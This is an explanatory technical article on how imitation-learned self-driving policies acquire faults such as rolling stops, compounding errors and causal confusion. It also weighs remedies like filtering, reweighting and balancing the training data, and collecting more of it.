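# Correcting unwanted behaviours in imitation-learned driving policies: changing the training data or adding negative feedback

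## How a driving model picks up bad habits

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that takes in a car's sensor data, chiefly camera images, and outputs a planned path or commands for steering, throttle and brake. Engineers usually train this network, called a policy, by imitation learning. They collect recordings, called demonstrations, of people driving or of an expert program driving in a simulator, and adjust the network until its output matches what the driver did. They don't have to write a rule for every situation, but the policy learns the drivers' faults along with their skills, and it develops other faults that no driver in the recordings had. Developers can respond by dropping, reweighting or adding demonstrations, or by training the policy on information about what it did wrong, such as a human takeover, a rejected path or a penalty in simulation. The best response to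 a fault depends a good deal on where the fault came from.

### The rolling stop

Many drivers roll slowly through stop signs without stopping. Tesla's driver-assistance software has done the same, at first because engineers programmed it to. In October 2020 the company released a version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta with a function called "rolling stop". According to Tesla's description in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car could pass through an all-way-stop intersection at up to 5.6 mph if seven conditions held. For instance, the driver had to have the function switched on, the car had to detect no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Otherwise, the car stopped completely. Tesla knew of no collisions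 caused by the function. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, it recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the function with a software update, a simple repair because the behaviour came from one identifiable piece of code.

A year later, stop signs were again a concern in a recall of 362,758 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) lists four concerns, including how long the car appeared to stand still at certain stop signs, particularly when nobody else was at the intersection. Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis but issued the recall.

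By then Tesla was moving from written rules to imitation. Greenspun (2023) quotes a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk in which a Tesla engineer describes a planner that learns from "millions of examples of what humans have done". Version 12 of FSD took this approach, and Musk demonstrated it on a live stream in August 2023. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports his claim that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ and version 12 basically none, with no line telling the car to stop at a stop sign. During the drive, Ashok Elluswamy, who led the Autopilot software team, said only 0.5 percent of humans actually stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted. On the same drive, the car slowed at a stop sign, rolled over the painted line and went on.

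Elluswamy's 0.5 percent figure comes from Tesla's own data, not an independent measurement, and its meaning is uncertain. Notebookcheck reported that Musk first said about 5 percent before his companion corrected him, and it described the figure as the share of drivers who come to a complete halt at *all* stop signs. A driver who halts nine times out of ten would not count towards that share but would still supply mostly good demonstrations. Training depends on the proportion of recorded stops that are complete, which could be well above 0.5 percent. Still, Tesla would have had little reason to train the car specially to stop if plain imitation had been enough.

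Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier in support of European approval, still describes the core of FSD as a network that imitates high-quality, safe human driving. Version 15, which began reaching early-access customers in November 2026 according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), extends the learning to navigation. The software now learns the start and end of a trip from the fleet's route preferences.

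### What imitation optimises

In a survey of the methods that developers apply after imitation, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the imitation objective in a form that covers most current systems:

minimise over θ:  (1/N) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, π(oᵢ; θ))

Here oᵢ is what the car observed in example i, yᵢ is what the expert did, and π is the policy, with adjustable weights θ. The loss L measures the gap between the policy's output and the expert's action, and training adjusts θ to minimise the average loss over all N examples. No term in the expression depends on whether yᵢ was good driving.

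A short calculation shows what follows for the stop sign. Take a policy that gives a probability to each of two options, stopping and rolling, and suppose that drivers in the recordings rolled in a fraction p of otherwise identical situations. The usual loss for such a choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to what the driver did. If the policy gives rolling the probability q, its average loss is

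−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

and the derivative is zero only where q = p. The best possible fit therefore reproduces the frequency of the habit. If 99.5 percent of recorded stops were rolling ones, a policy that chose its actions according to these probabilities would roll 99.5 percent of the time. A larger network, longer training or more recordings of the same kind would only bring q closer to p. To move the target itself, developers must alter p, for example by giving the rare complete stops a far larger weight, or else add something to the objective besides imitation.

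The result can be worse for the many policies that output a single speed or path instead of probabilities. The best single prediction is the mean of the demonstrated speeds under a squared-error loss and the median under an absolute-error loss. If 995 drivers cross the line at 5 mph and five stop, the mean is 4.975 mph and the median is 5 mph, so the car rolls through every stop sign. A policy that always takes its most probable option does the same.

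Real networks fall between these ideal cases, and the blending can even be useful. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger) describes a policy trained in the CARLA driving simulator on a demonstrator program that used only four target speeds: 0, 7, 18 and 29 km/h. But the policy's planned speeds covered the whole range from 0 to 29. It slowed down when the future was uncertain, for instance when a cyclist might cut in, and so had time to stop. A version that always chose the single most likely speed had more collisions with other vehicles, 1.25 per kilometre instead of 0.70. A version that averaged the speeds according to its confidence in each had 0.83.

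The rolling stop is an example of the simplest kind of unwanted behaviour, in which the policy copies a fault in the demonstrators' driving. Tesla tried to keep bad driving out of the training data. According to the passage Greenspun quotes, human labellers graded video clips, looking for what a five-star Uber driver would do. This grading should catch abrupt or discourteous driving, but a passenger may well give five stars to a driver who rolls through an empty intersection.

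### Errors that compound

A policy can also go wrong when every demonstration is flawless. An expert's recordings show the situations that an expert gets into, with the car near the middle of its lane and at a sensible speed. The policy's small errors each take the car slightly away from those situations. It then encounters views that the training data hardly cover, so it makes more errors and the car moves further off. This gap between the situations in the training data and those produced by the policy's own driving is called distribution shift. Yang and colleagues give the example of a minor deviation from the lane centre that grows until the car leaves the drivable area. They also point out that the data contain few recoveries from such positions, which good drivers rarely need to make.

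In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how fast a policy's errors can add up. Suppose that a drive lasts T steps, that the policy errs with probability ε at each step while it stays in situations like the expert's, and that each step spent in error adds a penalty of at most 1. In the worst case the policy never recovers from its first error, so an error at step t adds a penalty of up to T − t + 1. Summing ε(T − t + 1) over all the steps gives roughly εT²/2, and their bound on the extra penalty is εT². If each error affected only one step, the total would be only εT. With one error per thousand steps, the bound is 10 for a drive of 100 steps and 40 for a drive of 200, so doubling the number of steps quadruples the bound. One remedy suggested by this analysis is to have an expert label the situations that the policy itself reaches, as in the procedure called DAgger.

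The quadratic figure is a worst case that assumes nothing brings the car back on course. An experiment by Jaeger and colleagues shows how much that assumption matters. They trained the same network twice. The version that received commands such as "turn right at the next intersection" strayed from the test routes 0.86 times per kilometre and completed 56 percent of the distance. The other version received target points, which are map positions in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. It never strayed from the route and completed 84 percent of the distance. When the researchers forced the car out of its lane, this second version steered towards the nearest target point, which undid the accumulated error. It relied on the target points to do this, and neither version had learned to recover in general.

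### Wrong cues

A policy that steers towards the next target point works while the point is near, but when the point lies beyond a bend, the policy heads straight for it, cuts the turn and enters the opposing lane. In the recordings, the expert's path always ran through the target points, so steering towards them produced nearly the same actions as following the road, and the training loss differed little between the two. Researchers call it causal confusion when a policy relies on a cue that accompanies the right action in the data without being the reason for it.

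The car's own recent motion is an especially easy cue for a policy to rely on, because a driver's action is almost always the same as it was a fraction of a second earlier. In a minute of driving at ten decisions per second, a driver might start braking once and release the brake once. A policy that infers the previous action from the last few camera frames and repeats it would match the driver on 598 of the 600 decisions, missing only the two where the action changed. This policy looks excellent on the recordings because the human driver starts each new manoeuvre for it to continue, but on the road it has no driver to copy and doesn't start braking, a failure known as the copycat problem.

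In a stationary car, the same fault is called the inertia problem. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) provides the classic measurements, from policies trained on up to 100 hours of driving in CARLA. The demonstrator was a program with full knowledge of the scene that always obeyed the traffic rules and never hit anything, so the policies had no bad habits to copy. But in nearly every recorded frame of a car waiting at a red light, the car was still waiting a moment later. The network received the car's speed as an input and learned to associate low speed with no throttle. When driving, it stopped too readily and had trouble starting again.

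The team measured the share of test drives that failed with the car standing still and the throttle untouched for at least the last eight seconds. That share rose with the amount of training data, and most of the best results came from 10 hours of demonstrations instead of 100. The team attributed this to a lack of variety, since all the recordings came from one small simulated town and extra hours mainly added examples of the most common behaviour. The result is a reason not to assume that more data will stop a model from relying on a wrong cue, although it leaves open what effect 100 hours of more varied driving would have had.

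They partly fixed this by giving the network a second task, predicting the car's speed from the image, which pushed it to use visual evidence such as free road ahead and the state of the traffic lights. The demonstrations and the feedback stayed the same. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the proportion of drives completed without a collision rose from 66 to 90 percent on empty streets, from 54 to 56 percent in ordinary traffic and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck. Jaeger and colleagues likewise reduced the target-point shortcut by redesigning the part of the network that turns image features into a path, which raised route completion from 84 to 93 percent. These results are now dated and came from simulators and networks much simpler than today's, but the reasoning still applies to any policy that learns from recordings in which a cue and a cause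 occur together.

### A loss that ignores consequences

Most imitation losses measure distance from the expert's path, so they penalise a harmless deviation as much as a dangerous one of the same size. Suppose an expert passes a cyclist with a metre to spare. A policy that plans a path half a metre further out, over empty road, gets the same loss as one that plans a path half a metre closer in, which halves the gap. Yang and colleagues describe a similar problem with timing, where two paths can be equally far from the demonstration even though one is smooth and the other includes needless hard braking and acceleration.

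Even a policy that attends to the right cues can have this weakness, because its capacity for accuracy may be limited and a distance loss doesn't reflect where accuracy matters most. Averaging the loss over the dataset makes this worse. Most of the recordings show ordinary cruising, so a slight improvement there can outweigh a serious error in the two seconds before a collision.

Codevilla and colleagues trained two policies on identical data with identical settings, changing only the random seed, which fixes the network's starting weights and the order of the examples. One policy braked less reliably and tended to run into the vehicle in front. The other had fewer collisions but often stopped where there was no threat, and ran out of time. Across twelve such runs, success in dense traffic could vary by as much as 42 percent. These differences suggest that the training objective leaves much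 of a policy's behaviour undecided, so when a fault appears or disappears after retraining, the seed may be the cause.

### How developers test for bad habits

In open-loop testing, a program feeds the policy recorded scenes and compares its predictions with what the human did next, but the policy never controls the car. In closed-loop testing, the policy drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions affect what it sees next. Open-loop tests are cheap to run and can use real recordings, but they miss several of the faults above. Because each new frame comes from the expert's drive, errors cannot compound and the copycat policy scores well.

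A policy that copies a human driver's fault scores well on an open-loop test, because the test measures error against the recording. Suppose the driver rolled through a stop sign at 5 mph and the policy stops for two seconds. The policy is then about four and a half metres behind the recorded position, and the test counts that gap as error. Codevilla and colleagues noted in 2019 that good results on recorded data do not necessarily mean good driving.

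One of two scores that recur in recent work is the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), from the NAVSIM v2 benchmark, which rates a planned path from 0 to 100. According to Yang and colleagues, it combines collision avoidance, staying on the drivable area, compliance with traffic rules, time to collision (how soon the car would hit something if everyone kept going), comfort and progress. They class the benchmark as pseudo-closed-loop. The scoring program works out where the plan would lead from a given scene, but the policy does not drive on through live traffic for minutes at a time. EPDMS can therefore distinguish the two passes of the cyclist, which a plain distance measure cannot, but it largely misses errors that build up slowly over a long route.

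Driving Score comes from CARLA, and Bench2Drive, a later benchmark built on the same simulator, uses it as its main closed-loop result. Jaeger and colleagues describe it as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by an infraction factor that starts at 1.0 and shrinks with every infraction. A car that completes 90 percent of a route and commits one infraction with a factor of 0.6 scores 54, and a second infraction of the same kind lowers the score to 32.4. Cars with different faults can get the same score. A car that obeys every rule but stops for good at the halfway point scores 50, and so does a car that finishes the route with infractions that halve its factor. The first car has the inertia problem and the second drives recklessly, so they need different repairs.

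Diagnosis is even harder on public roads. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into reports of Teslas running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road with FSD engaged. The investigation covered 2.9 million vehicles, and by December the agency was looking at 62 complaints (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). According to NHTSA, in at least some of the red-light cases the car stopped completely and then drove into the intersection, and several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland.

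People do run red lights, so the network might have copied the fault. But stopping first and then going would be an odd thing to copy, and a misleading cue at that intersection would explain the repetition there at least as well. The complaints alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but an engineer with access to the training data could look for drivers who did the same thing at similar intersections. If there are none, there are no examples to filter out.

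## The case for filtering and reweighting the training data

When the recordings contain drivers committing the fault, developers can remove those segments or give them less weight, then retrain the policy. A policy tends to repeat a habit as often as its training data show it, so the same network and training procedure will produce different driving.

Filtering and reweighting recorded driving data demands less than other repairs because it requires neither a reward nor mistakes made by the policy. To design a reward, someone has to express good driving as a number, and the policy may exploit anything the number omits. A policy that learns from its own mistakes has to make them first, either on a road or in a simulator that may not match one. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, likewise credit imitation learning with avoiding explicit reward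 design. They also recommend recording which data trained each version of a model, so that developers can trace an improvement or a new fault to the examples they added or removed.

### A weight for each example

Filtering, reweighting and balancing all amount to choosing a weight wᵢ for each example i. The imitation objective becomes

minimise over θ:  Σᵢ wᵢ L(yᵢ, π(oᵢ; θ)) / Σᵢ wᵢ

Ordinary imitation gives every training example the same weight. Filtering removes an example by setting its weight to zero. Reweighting keeps the doubtful examples but gives the better ones larger weights, which work much like rewards for the recorded actions. Balancing gives larger weights to rarer kinds of example. Developers sort the data into groups, such as turns, lane changes and waiting at lights, and divide each example's weight by its group's share of the data. If left turns make up 1 percent of the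 data and waiting makes up 40 percent, each left turn counts 40 times as much as each moment of waiting, and the two groups have equal influence on the policy.

To filter out rolling stops, a developer would first use a map or the camera images to find every approach to a stop sign, then check in the car's log whether its speed reached zero before the line. The developer would delete the approaches that fail this check, keep the rest of each drive, retrain the policy and test in a simulator whether it now stops.

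### One million stop signs

Suppose the data contain one million approaches to stop signs, and the drivers stopped completely in 0.5 percent of them (Elluswamy's figure, read as a share of stops). Filtering out the rest leaves 5,000 approaches. Those may be enough to learn from, but they probably cover fewer intersections and less varied weather than the full million. The 995,000 deleted approaches also contained useful behaviour, such as slowing down for a junction or yielding to a pedestrian.

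Reweighting keeps them. For full stops to make up 90 percent of the total weight, the weight w of each one has to satisfy

5,000w / (5,000w + 995,000) = 0.9

which gives w = 9 × 995,000 / 5,000 = 1,791. A policy that chooses its actions according to the fitted probabilities would then roll through 10 percent of stop signs instead of 99.5 percent. A policy that always takes its most probable option would stop every time, and any weight above 199 would be enough for that. Getting the rolling stops down to 1 percent of the weight would take w = 19,701.

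Weights this large make training noisy. Networks learn from small batches of examples, and a random batch of 100 approaches contains no full stop about 61 percent of the time. Those batches all push the policy towards rolling. In a batch with a single full stop, that example has 18 times the weight of the other 99 together. Developers can avoid this noise by leaving the loss unchanged and drawing the full stops more often, but then the network trains repeatedly on the same 5,000 clips. In one million draws, each full stop comes up 180 times on average and each rolling stop about 0.1 times. The network may memorise particular intersections without learning what a stop sign requires.

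The effective sample size is a standard measure of the damage. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is about 6,170. An average over the million weighted approaches is therefore about as uncertain as an average over 6,170 equally weighted ones, which is hardly more than the 5,000 that filtering leaves.

Labelling mistakes matter more when good examples are rare. If a detector finds every real full stop but also accepts 1 percent of the rolling stops, it keeps 5,000 good examples and 9,950 bad ones, about twice as many. For 90 percent of the filtered examples to be real full stops, the detector has to accept fewer than 6 in every 10,000 rolling stops. A detector that uses the car's own speed record could probably meet that standard, but a human grader judging whether the driving looked considerate would have more trouble.

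### Why the few who stopped did so

Even perfect labels leave a selection problem. What follows is reasoning with invented numbers, not a finding from an experiment. Drivers who stop completely may have a reason other than the sign, most obviously a car crossing in front of them. Suppose there is cross traffic at 100,000 of the million approaches, and that 4,500 of the 5,000 full stops happen there. With each full stop weighted 1,791 times, the weight divides as follows:

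| Situation | Full stops | Rolling stops | Full stops' share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross traffic | 4,500 | 95,500 | 98.8% |
| Empty intersection | 500 | 899,500 | 49.9% |
| All approaches | 5,000 | 995,000 | 90.0% |

The overall share is 90 percent, as intended. But at an empty intersection, the best-fitting policy still rolls through slightly more often than it stops, so a policy that always takes its most probable option would roll through every one. The repair would appear to work in any test with other cars around but fail at empty intersections, which were NHTSA's particular concern in 2023.

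Filtering has a related weakness. At stop signs, it leaves only examples of drivers stopping, but nine out of ten of these include a crossing car. Elsewhere in the data, drivers go straight through empty intersections where they have priority. A network can fit nearly all of this data by stopping for cars and ignoring signs. That would be another case of causal confusion, and this time the filter would have strengthened the misleading cue.

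A developer who suspects this can weight the two situations separately. To reach 90 percent at empty intersections, each full stop there needs a weight of 16,191, and the policy's behaviour there then depends on 500 recordings. The developer also has to think of cross traffic, and some reasons for stopping, such as a driving examiner in the passenger seat, are not recorded in the data.

### Choosing the drivers

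A carmaker with a large fleet can select whole drivers instead of individual clips, as the Chinese company Li Auto did for its end-to-end system in 2024. In KrASIA's *Why Li Auto is revving up its smart driving efforts, chasing Tesla*, Lang Xianpeng, its vice president for smart driving research, says only 3 percent of its 800,000 owners, about 24,000 people, met the standard for training data. Together with high-quality data from earlier work, they supplied millions of clips, each several seconds long. Li Auto based the standard on its own teams' subjective evaluations. It excluded even highly skilled drivers if they often accelerated or braked sharply, triggered automatic emergency braking or steered suddenly, which Lang explained as "garbage in, garbage out". *Li Auto wants to arm wrestle with Tesla* (Chai, 2024), based on a second interview, reports the same 3 percent and Lang's view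 that the company only needs to tell the model to drive like an "experienced driver".

These interviews are good evidence that a large manufacturer filters heavily, but Lang doesn't compare the model with one trained on everybody's driving, so the benefit of filtering is unknown. Li Auto also kept some written rules to block extreme commands, such as turning the steering wheel 180 degrees. Its filtering criteria would probably miss rolling stops, because a driver who rolls over the line at 5 mph brakes gently and steers smoothly, and might well score better than one who halts.

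Smooth driving isn't always the best material for imitation. For *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues at the University of Tübingen trained policies for 38 kinds of difficult traffic scenario in the CARLA simulator. The policies imitated PDM-Lite, a program that gets the positions of other road users directly from the simulator. When the program predicted that a pedestrian would step into the road, it slowed down early, usually while a parked vehicle still hid the pedestrian from the camera. The researchers adjusted it to brake later and harder, so that it stopped about four metres short of a pedestrian in plain view. Policies trained on the new demonstrations hit pedestrians about a quarter as often, although the program's own collision rate didn't change.

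The researchers think the new recordings probably gave the policy a clear signal to learn from, because the car braked when a pedestrian stood right in front of it. In the old recordings, the car had often slowed for someone the camera could hardly see. Choosing the smoother demonstrator would have been a mistake here, and using a filter that penalises sharp braking could be the same mistake. Recordings of human drivers should have less of this problem, because humans can't see through parked vans. But human drivers turn their heads and remember roads they have driven before, so they still have information that the policy lacks.

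### Choosing the groups

Balancing seems to suit driving data because so much of it is uneventful. *FlowDrive* (Wang, Taş and colleagues, 2025) reports that a sample of one million scenes from nuPlan, a large dataset of recorded human driving, might include 350,000 in which the car is stationary and only one in which it changes lanes with a vehicle ahead.

The result of reweighting depends on how developers define the groups. Zimmerlin and colleagues used a policy that picks a target speed from eight classes between 0 and 20 m/s. Its standard training weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency, so the most common class, 0 m/s, received a weight of 0.29, while 16 m/s received 4.76. Without the weights, the policy's Driving Score rose from 82 to 85 on 400 short routes, averaged over three training runs.

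The zero class gave the same low weight to two kinds of frame. Long waits at red lights are repetitive, so a low weight is appropriate, but stops for pedestrians and stop signs are some of the most important frames in the data. The researchers believe the low weight made ignoring a short braking phase an easy shortcut for the policy. A developer who used such weights to balance a dataset could therefore make rolling stops more likely.

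Wang and colleagues compared two ways of grouping training examples for a planner that receives a map and the positions of other road users instead of camera images. The first used nuPlan's scenario labels. The second used a clustering algorithm to sort the recorded paths into 20 groups by their course over time, which separated sharp turns, fast driving and standing still. In both cases, examples were sampled in inverse proportion to the size of their group. In closed-loop tests with reacting traffic, the planner scored 81.91 out of 100 without balancing, 80.08 with scenario labels and 85.37 with path clusters. Balancing by scenario label had only slightly reduced the number of stationary examples and had made some other common paths even more common.

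The advantage of clustering was smaller, 91.21 against 90.30, when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements. On interPlan, a harder test with surprises such as pedestrians suddenly entering the road, the score rose from 31.42 to 36.96. The score for starting a left turn rose from 67.78 to 76.29, but the score for following another vehicle in lane fell from 86.32 to 81.24. That fall is based on only 15 test scenes and may be chance, although some loss would be unsurprising, because giving rare manoeuvres more weight leaves less for ordinary driving.

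Balancing did not stop the planner from speeding. Wang and colleagues note that the human drivers often broke the speed limit and the planner learned to do the same. If drivers speed in most of the groups, changing the groups' proportions can't remove the behaviour. For the best-scoring version of the planner, the team added a rule after the network that adjusts the planned path to keep it within the limit.

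Xu and colleagues suggest weighting scenes by their value for training, using a score that adds the scene's risk, the model's uncertainty about it and its distance from the existing training data. Developers have to keep recalculating the score because a scene loses its value once the model can handle it. The score is sensible for finding important scenes, but it doesn't measure how well the driver responded. A driver who rolls through a stop sign in front of a cyclist creates a risky and unusual scene, which would get a high weight unless the developers also checked the driving.

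### Making shortcuts harder to learn

Changing the training data can also counter faults that no driver demonstrated, such as the copycat problem. One method is to thin out the frames in which nothing changes, which Zimmerlin and colleagues did to remove redundant data. They kept every frame in which the target speed changed by more than 0.1 m/s or the direction to a point on the planned path changed by more than 0.5 degrees, plus a random 14 percent of the remaining frames. This left 51 percent of the dataset, and they trained for twice as many passes.

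The same rule should make a policy less likely to learn to copy the previous action. In the earlier example of a minute's driving, a policy that repeated the previous action was right on 598 of 600 decisions. If a developer kept the two frames where the action changed and 14 percent of the others, that policy would be right on about 84 of 86, so its error rate would be roughly seven times as high.

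The test of the Tübingen filter was weak, however. The filtered policy scored 5.6 on the official CARLA leaderboard and an unfiltered one scored 5.2, but they were entered in different tracks of the leaderboard, and two entries of the same policy could differ by more than a point. The team had also programmed its car to stop after 1.5 km, on routes averaging about 10 km, because infractions committed beyond that point would lower the score more than the extra distance would raise it. On practice routes, stopping after 1 km raised the score from 0.70 to 4.81 without improving the driving. The comparison supports at most the conclusion that removing half the frames did no obvious harm.

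KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) instead controls when the network receives the misleading cue. KE:SAI is a research group that counts the target-point study by Jaeger and colleagues among its earlier work. In November 2026 it released a complete three-stage recipe for a camera-only policy that trains in under a day on about 1,800 hours of public recordings.

In pretraining, the network learns to map the scene from a bird's-eye view and locate the objects in it. It does no planning and receives neither the car's speed nor any target points, so it can't learn to copy the car's motion and has to interpret the images. In midtraining, KE:SAI attaches a planner that also receives the current speed. The planner could now learn to copy the car's motion, but it starts with visual features that already describe the road and the vehicles ahead.

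KE:SAI adds target points only in posttraining, when it freezes the part of the network that processes images. This stage is mainly meant to stop the planner from steering blindly towards the points. The training program drops each of the three points with a probability of 91 percent, so about 75 percent of the examples (0.91³) contain none and the planner has to rely on the camera. The policy always receives an image from one second earlier as well as the current one. With a single image, the planner would have to infer how the scene was moving from the car's own speed alone.

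With the same amount of computing, adding target points last worked better than supplying them to the planner from the start. KE:SAI tested one set of weights on six benchmarks and reports results on a par with the best published policies that also rely purely on imitating human driving. It also reports beating NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, a model trained on 80,000 hours of curated recordings, in the AlpaSim simulator. These overall scores can't show how much of the success comes from withholding the speed at first. Withholding it also wouldn't cure a habit that the drivers really had, so a policy with excellent vision could recognise the stop sign and still roll past it.

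### Finding bad examples automatically

Rolling stops can be found in a speed log, but many faults have no such simple test, and a fleet produces more recordings than people can grade. Researchers who train robot arms have built filters that grade recordings automatically. Their results don't come from driving, but the robots also learn by imitating demonstrators who vary in skill.

*SCIZOR* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to estimate how much time passed between two images from a demonstration. If two seconds of recording look like half a second of normal progress, the operator has probably fumbled, and the segment gets a score of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. SCIZOR spreads these scores over individual moments and removes the moments that score highest. A second filter deletes near-duplicates. It compares actions as well as images, so it can keep similar-looking scenes in which the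 operator acted differently.

On three collections of robot data, SCIZOR raised success rates by 5.4, 8.1 and 32.9 percentage points while deleting 29.6, 15.8 and 7.9 percent of the examples, respectively. Deleting the same amount at random gave results 16.1 points worse on average, so the gain came from choosing the right examples to delete. The largest improvement was on real robots, with data that mixed the robots' own attempts with human corrections.

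Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SCIZOR assumes most of the data are good and tasks advance steadily. Both assumptions fail at stop signs. A full stop at an empty intersection is a couple of seconds without progress, and if 99.5 percent of drivers roll through, the network will learn rolling as the normal pace. Pauses were one of the three most common things SCIZOR removed from the robot data, so if it were used unchanged on stop signs, it might well delete the 5,000 good examples and keep the rest.

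Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, tested seven automatic scorers on data with planted faults. Bedi spoiled 40 percent of the demonstrations in a simple simulation of a robot arm carrying an object to a goal. In one experiment, the spoiled demonstrations had faults such as shaky movements or an early end. In another, the gripper opened on the way and dropped the object. For each scorer, Bedi trained a policy on 150 of the demonstrations it rated highest and measured how often the policy succeeded.

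The first kind of fault was fairly easy to remove. A scorer that detects statistical outliers raised the success rate from 55.3 to 71.3 percent, close to the 72.0 percent from clean demonstrations alone. Dropped objects were much harder to filter out. The success rate was 36.0 percent with no filtering and 62.7 percent with perfect filtering, and none of the scorers that used only the robot's actions gave a clear improvement. Selecting for smooth movement gave a success rate of 27.3 percent, apparently worse than no filtering, although the difference was within the variation between training runs.

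The only scorer that clearly helped also used the arm's path, comparing each demonstration with its nearest neighbours, and the policy trained on its selection reached 48.0 percent. Another scorer that used the arm's path detected the spoiled demonstrations almost as well, but the policy trained on its selection reached only 37.3 percent. A filter can detect bad examples and still improve the policy little, depending on which ones it misses and which good ones it discards.

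Bedi did only three training runs per result and deliberately chose one fault that would show up in the actions and one that would not, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other tasks. But a rolling stop is more like the dropped object than the shaky hand, because the car moves smoothly and does the wrong thing at one place.

Smoothness can still be a good guide when rough movement is the problem. In *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) ranked robot demonstrations by how much oscillation and abrupt correction they contained, which requires no trained policy or trial runs. For two tasks recorded by inexperienced users, they kept the smoother half of the demonstrations. These had average quality ratings of 2.67 and 2.64 out of 3, compared with 1.99 for a random half and 2.67 for the best possible selection. Policies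 trained on the smoother half also succeeded more often than policies trained on all the demonstrations.

In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) judged demonstrations by what happened when a robot copied them. They trained a policy on the full set, let it attempt the task and trained a classifier to tell its successes from its failures. They then used the classifier to score the original demonstrations and discarded those that looked more like failures. All the human demonstrators had completed the task, but some had used techniques that the robot couldn't repeat reliably, such as picking up a spoon by the edge of its bowl. Success rates rose by 15 to 35 percentage points, and fewer than 100 trial runs could be enough.

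PDM-Lite's early braking had the same kind of flaw, since it worked for the demonstrator but not for the policy that copied it. Trials of the policy can expose such examples, but they weaken the claim that filtering needs no unsafe driving. Sojib and colleagues object that running a policy trained on mixed-quality data can be risky on a real robot, and the risk is greater with a car. A developer could run the trials in a simulator, but would still have to define failure in a way that covers more than collisions, since nearly every rolling stop ends without one.

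## The case for collecting more good driving

Filtering and reweighting only work on situations that somebody has recorded. If no recording shows a tram crossing the car's lane, the policy extrapolates from the most similar situations in its training data. Supporters of collecting more data argue that many faults come from such gaps. A developer has to know about a fault to filter or penalise it, whereas a large and varied collection of demonstrations also fills gaps that nobody has noticed.

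A policy may not need an example of every combination of circumstances. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) sorted recordings into 23 kinds of scenario and left two out of training, one of which was steering round an obstacle at highway speed. With 50,000 demonstrations, the policy made larger errors in that scenario than in similar ones it had trained on, but with 2 million it did better there than in the familiar ones. It had apparently combined fast driving and low-speed swerves, which it had seen separately.

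### How error falls with data

A data scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to the amount of data it trained on. Researchers train the same kind of model on datasets of different sizes and fit a curve to the errors, usually of the form

E(D) = E∞ + βD⁻ᶜ

D is the amount of data, E is the error on unfamiliar recordings, and β and c are positive constants. E∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Each doubling of D multiplies the second term by 2⁻ᶜ and leaves E∞ unchanged.

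Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, fitted this curve to a camera-based policy at NVIDIA, using ten datasets of 16 to 8,192 hours. They measured how far the predicted position was from the real one three seconds ahead, and scaled the results so that the largest error was 1. The fit gave E∞ = 0.543, β = 1.358 and c = 0.396. At 8,192 hours, this works out as

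E = 0.543 + 1.358 × 8,192^(−0.396) ≈ 0.543 + 0.038 = 0.581

To reduce the error by another 5 percent, or 0.029, the company would have to bring the second term down from 0.038 to about 0.009. Each doubling of the data removes 24 percent of that term, so this would take slightly more than five doublings, or a dataset of nearly 300,000 hours. Naumann and colleagues estimate that it would take 273,000 additional hours, compared with about 4,000 for a 1 percent improvement. The policy's actual error at 8,192 hours was 0.912 metres, so a 5 percent improvement would reduce it by less than 5 centimetres. According to the fitted curve, no amount of data would give a 7 percent improvement.

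Extrapolations like this one can be too optimistic. A fit to datasets of up to 2,048 hours predicted that 4,793 hours would reduce the error to a level that actually took 8,192 hours to reach. Network size also matters. A version with a larger image encoder needed only about 3,000 hours to match the smaller one's best result, so a developer whose gains have stalled may need a bigger network before more data can help.

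Zheng and colleagues had earlier fitted a simpler law, without E∞, to datasets of 10,000 to 4 million demonstrations, the largest containing about 30,000 hours of driving. Their exponent was −0.188, so each doubling of the data reduced the average distance from the human's path by about 12 percent.

### Does the driving improve as well?

These laws describe open-loop error, and in both studies closed-loop driving improved less steadily. Zheng and colleagues tested their policies in simulations reconstructed from 100 real recordings. Navigation and efficiency scores kept rising with more data. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, but the gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Rule compliance rose overall but unevenly, which the researchers attribute to causal confusion and to a loss function that doesn't include traffic rules. Several of them worked at Li Auto, which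 trains on its customers' driving, so the carmaker had early evidence that more data alone might not be enough. But the open-loop and closed-loop tests used different scenes, which may explain part of the difference.

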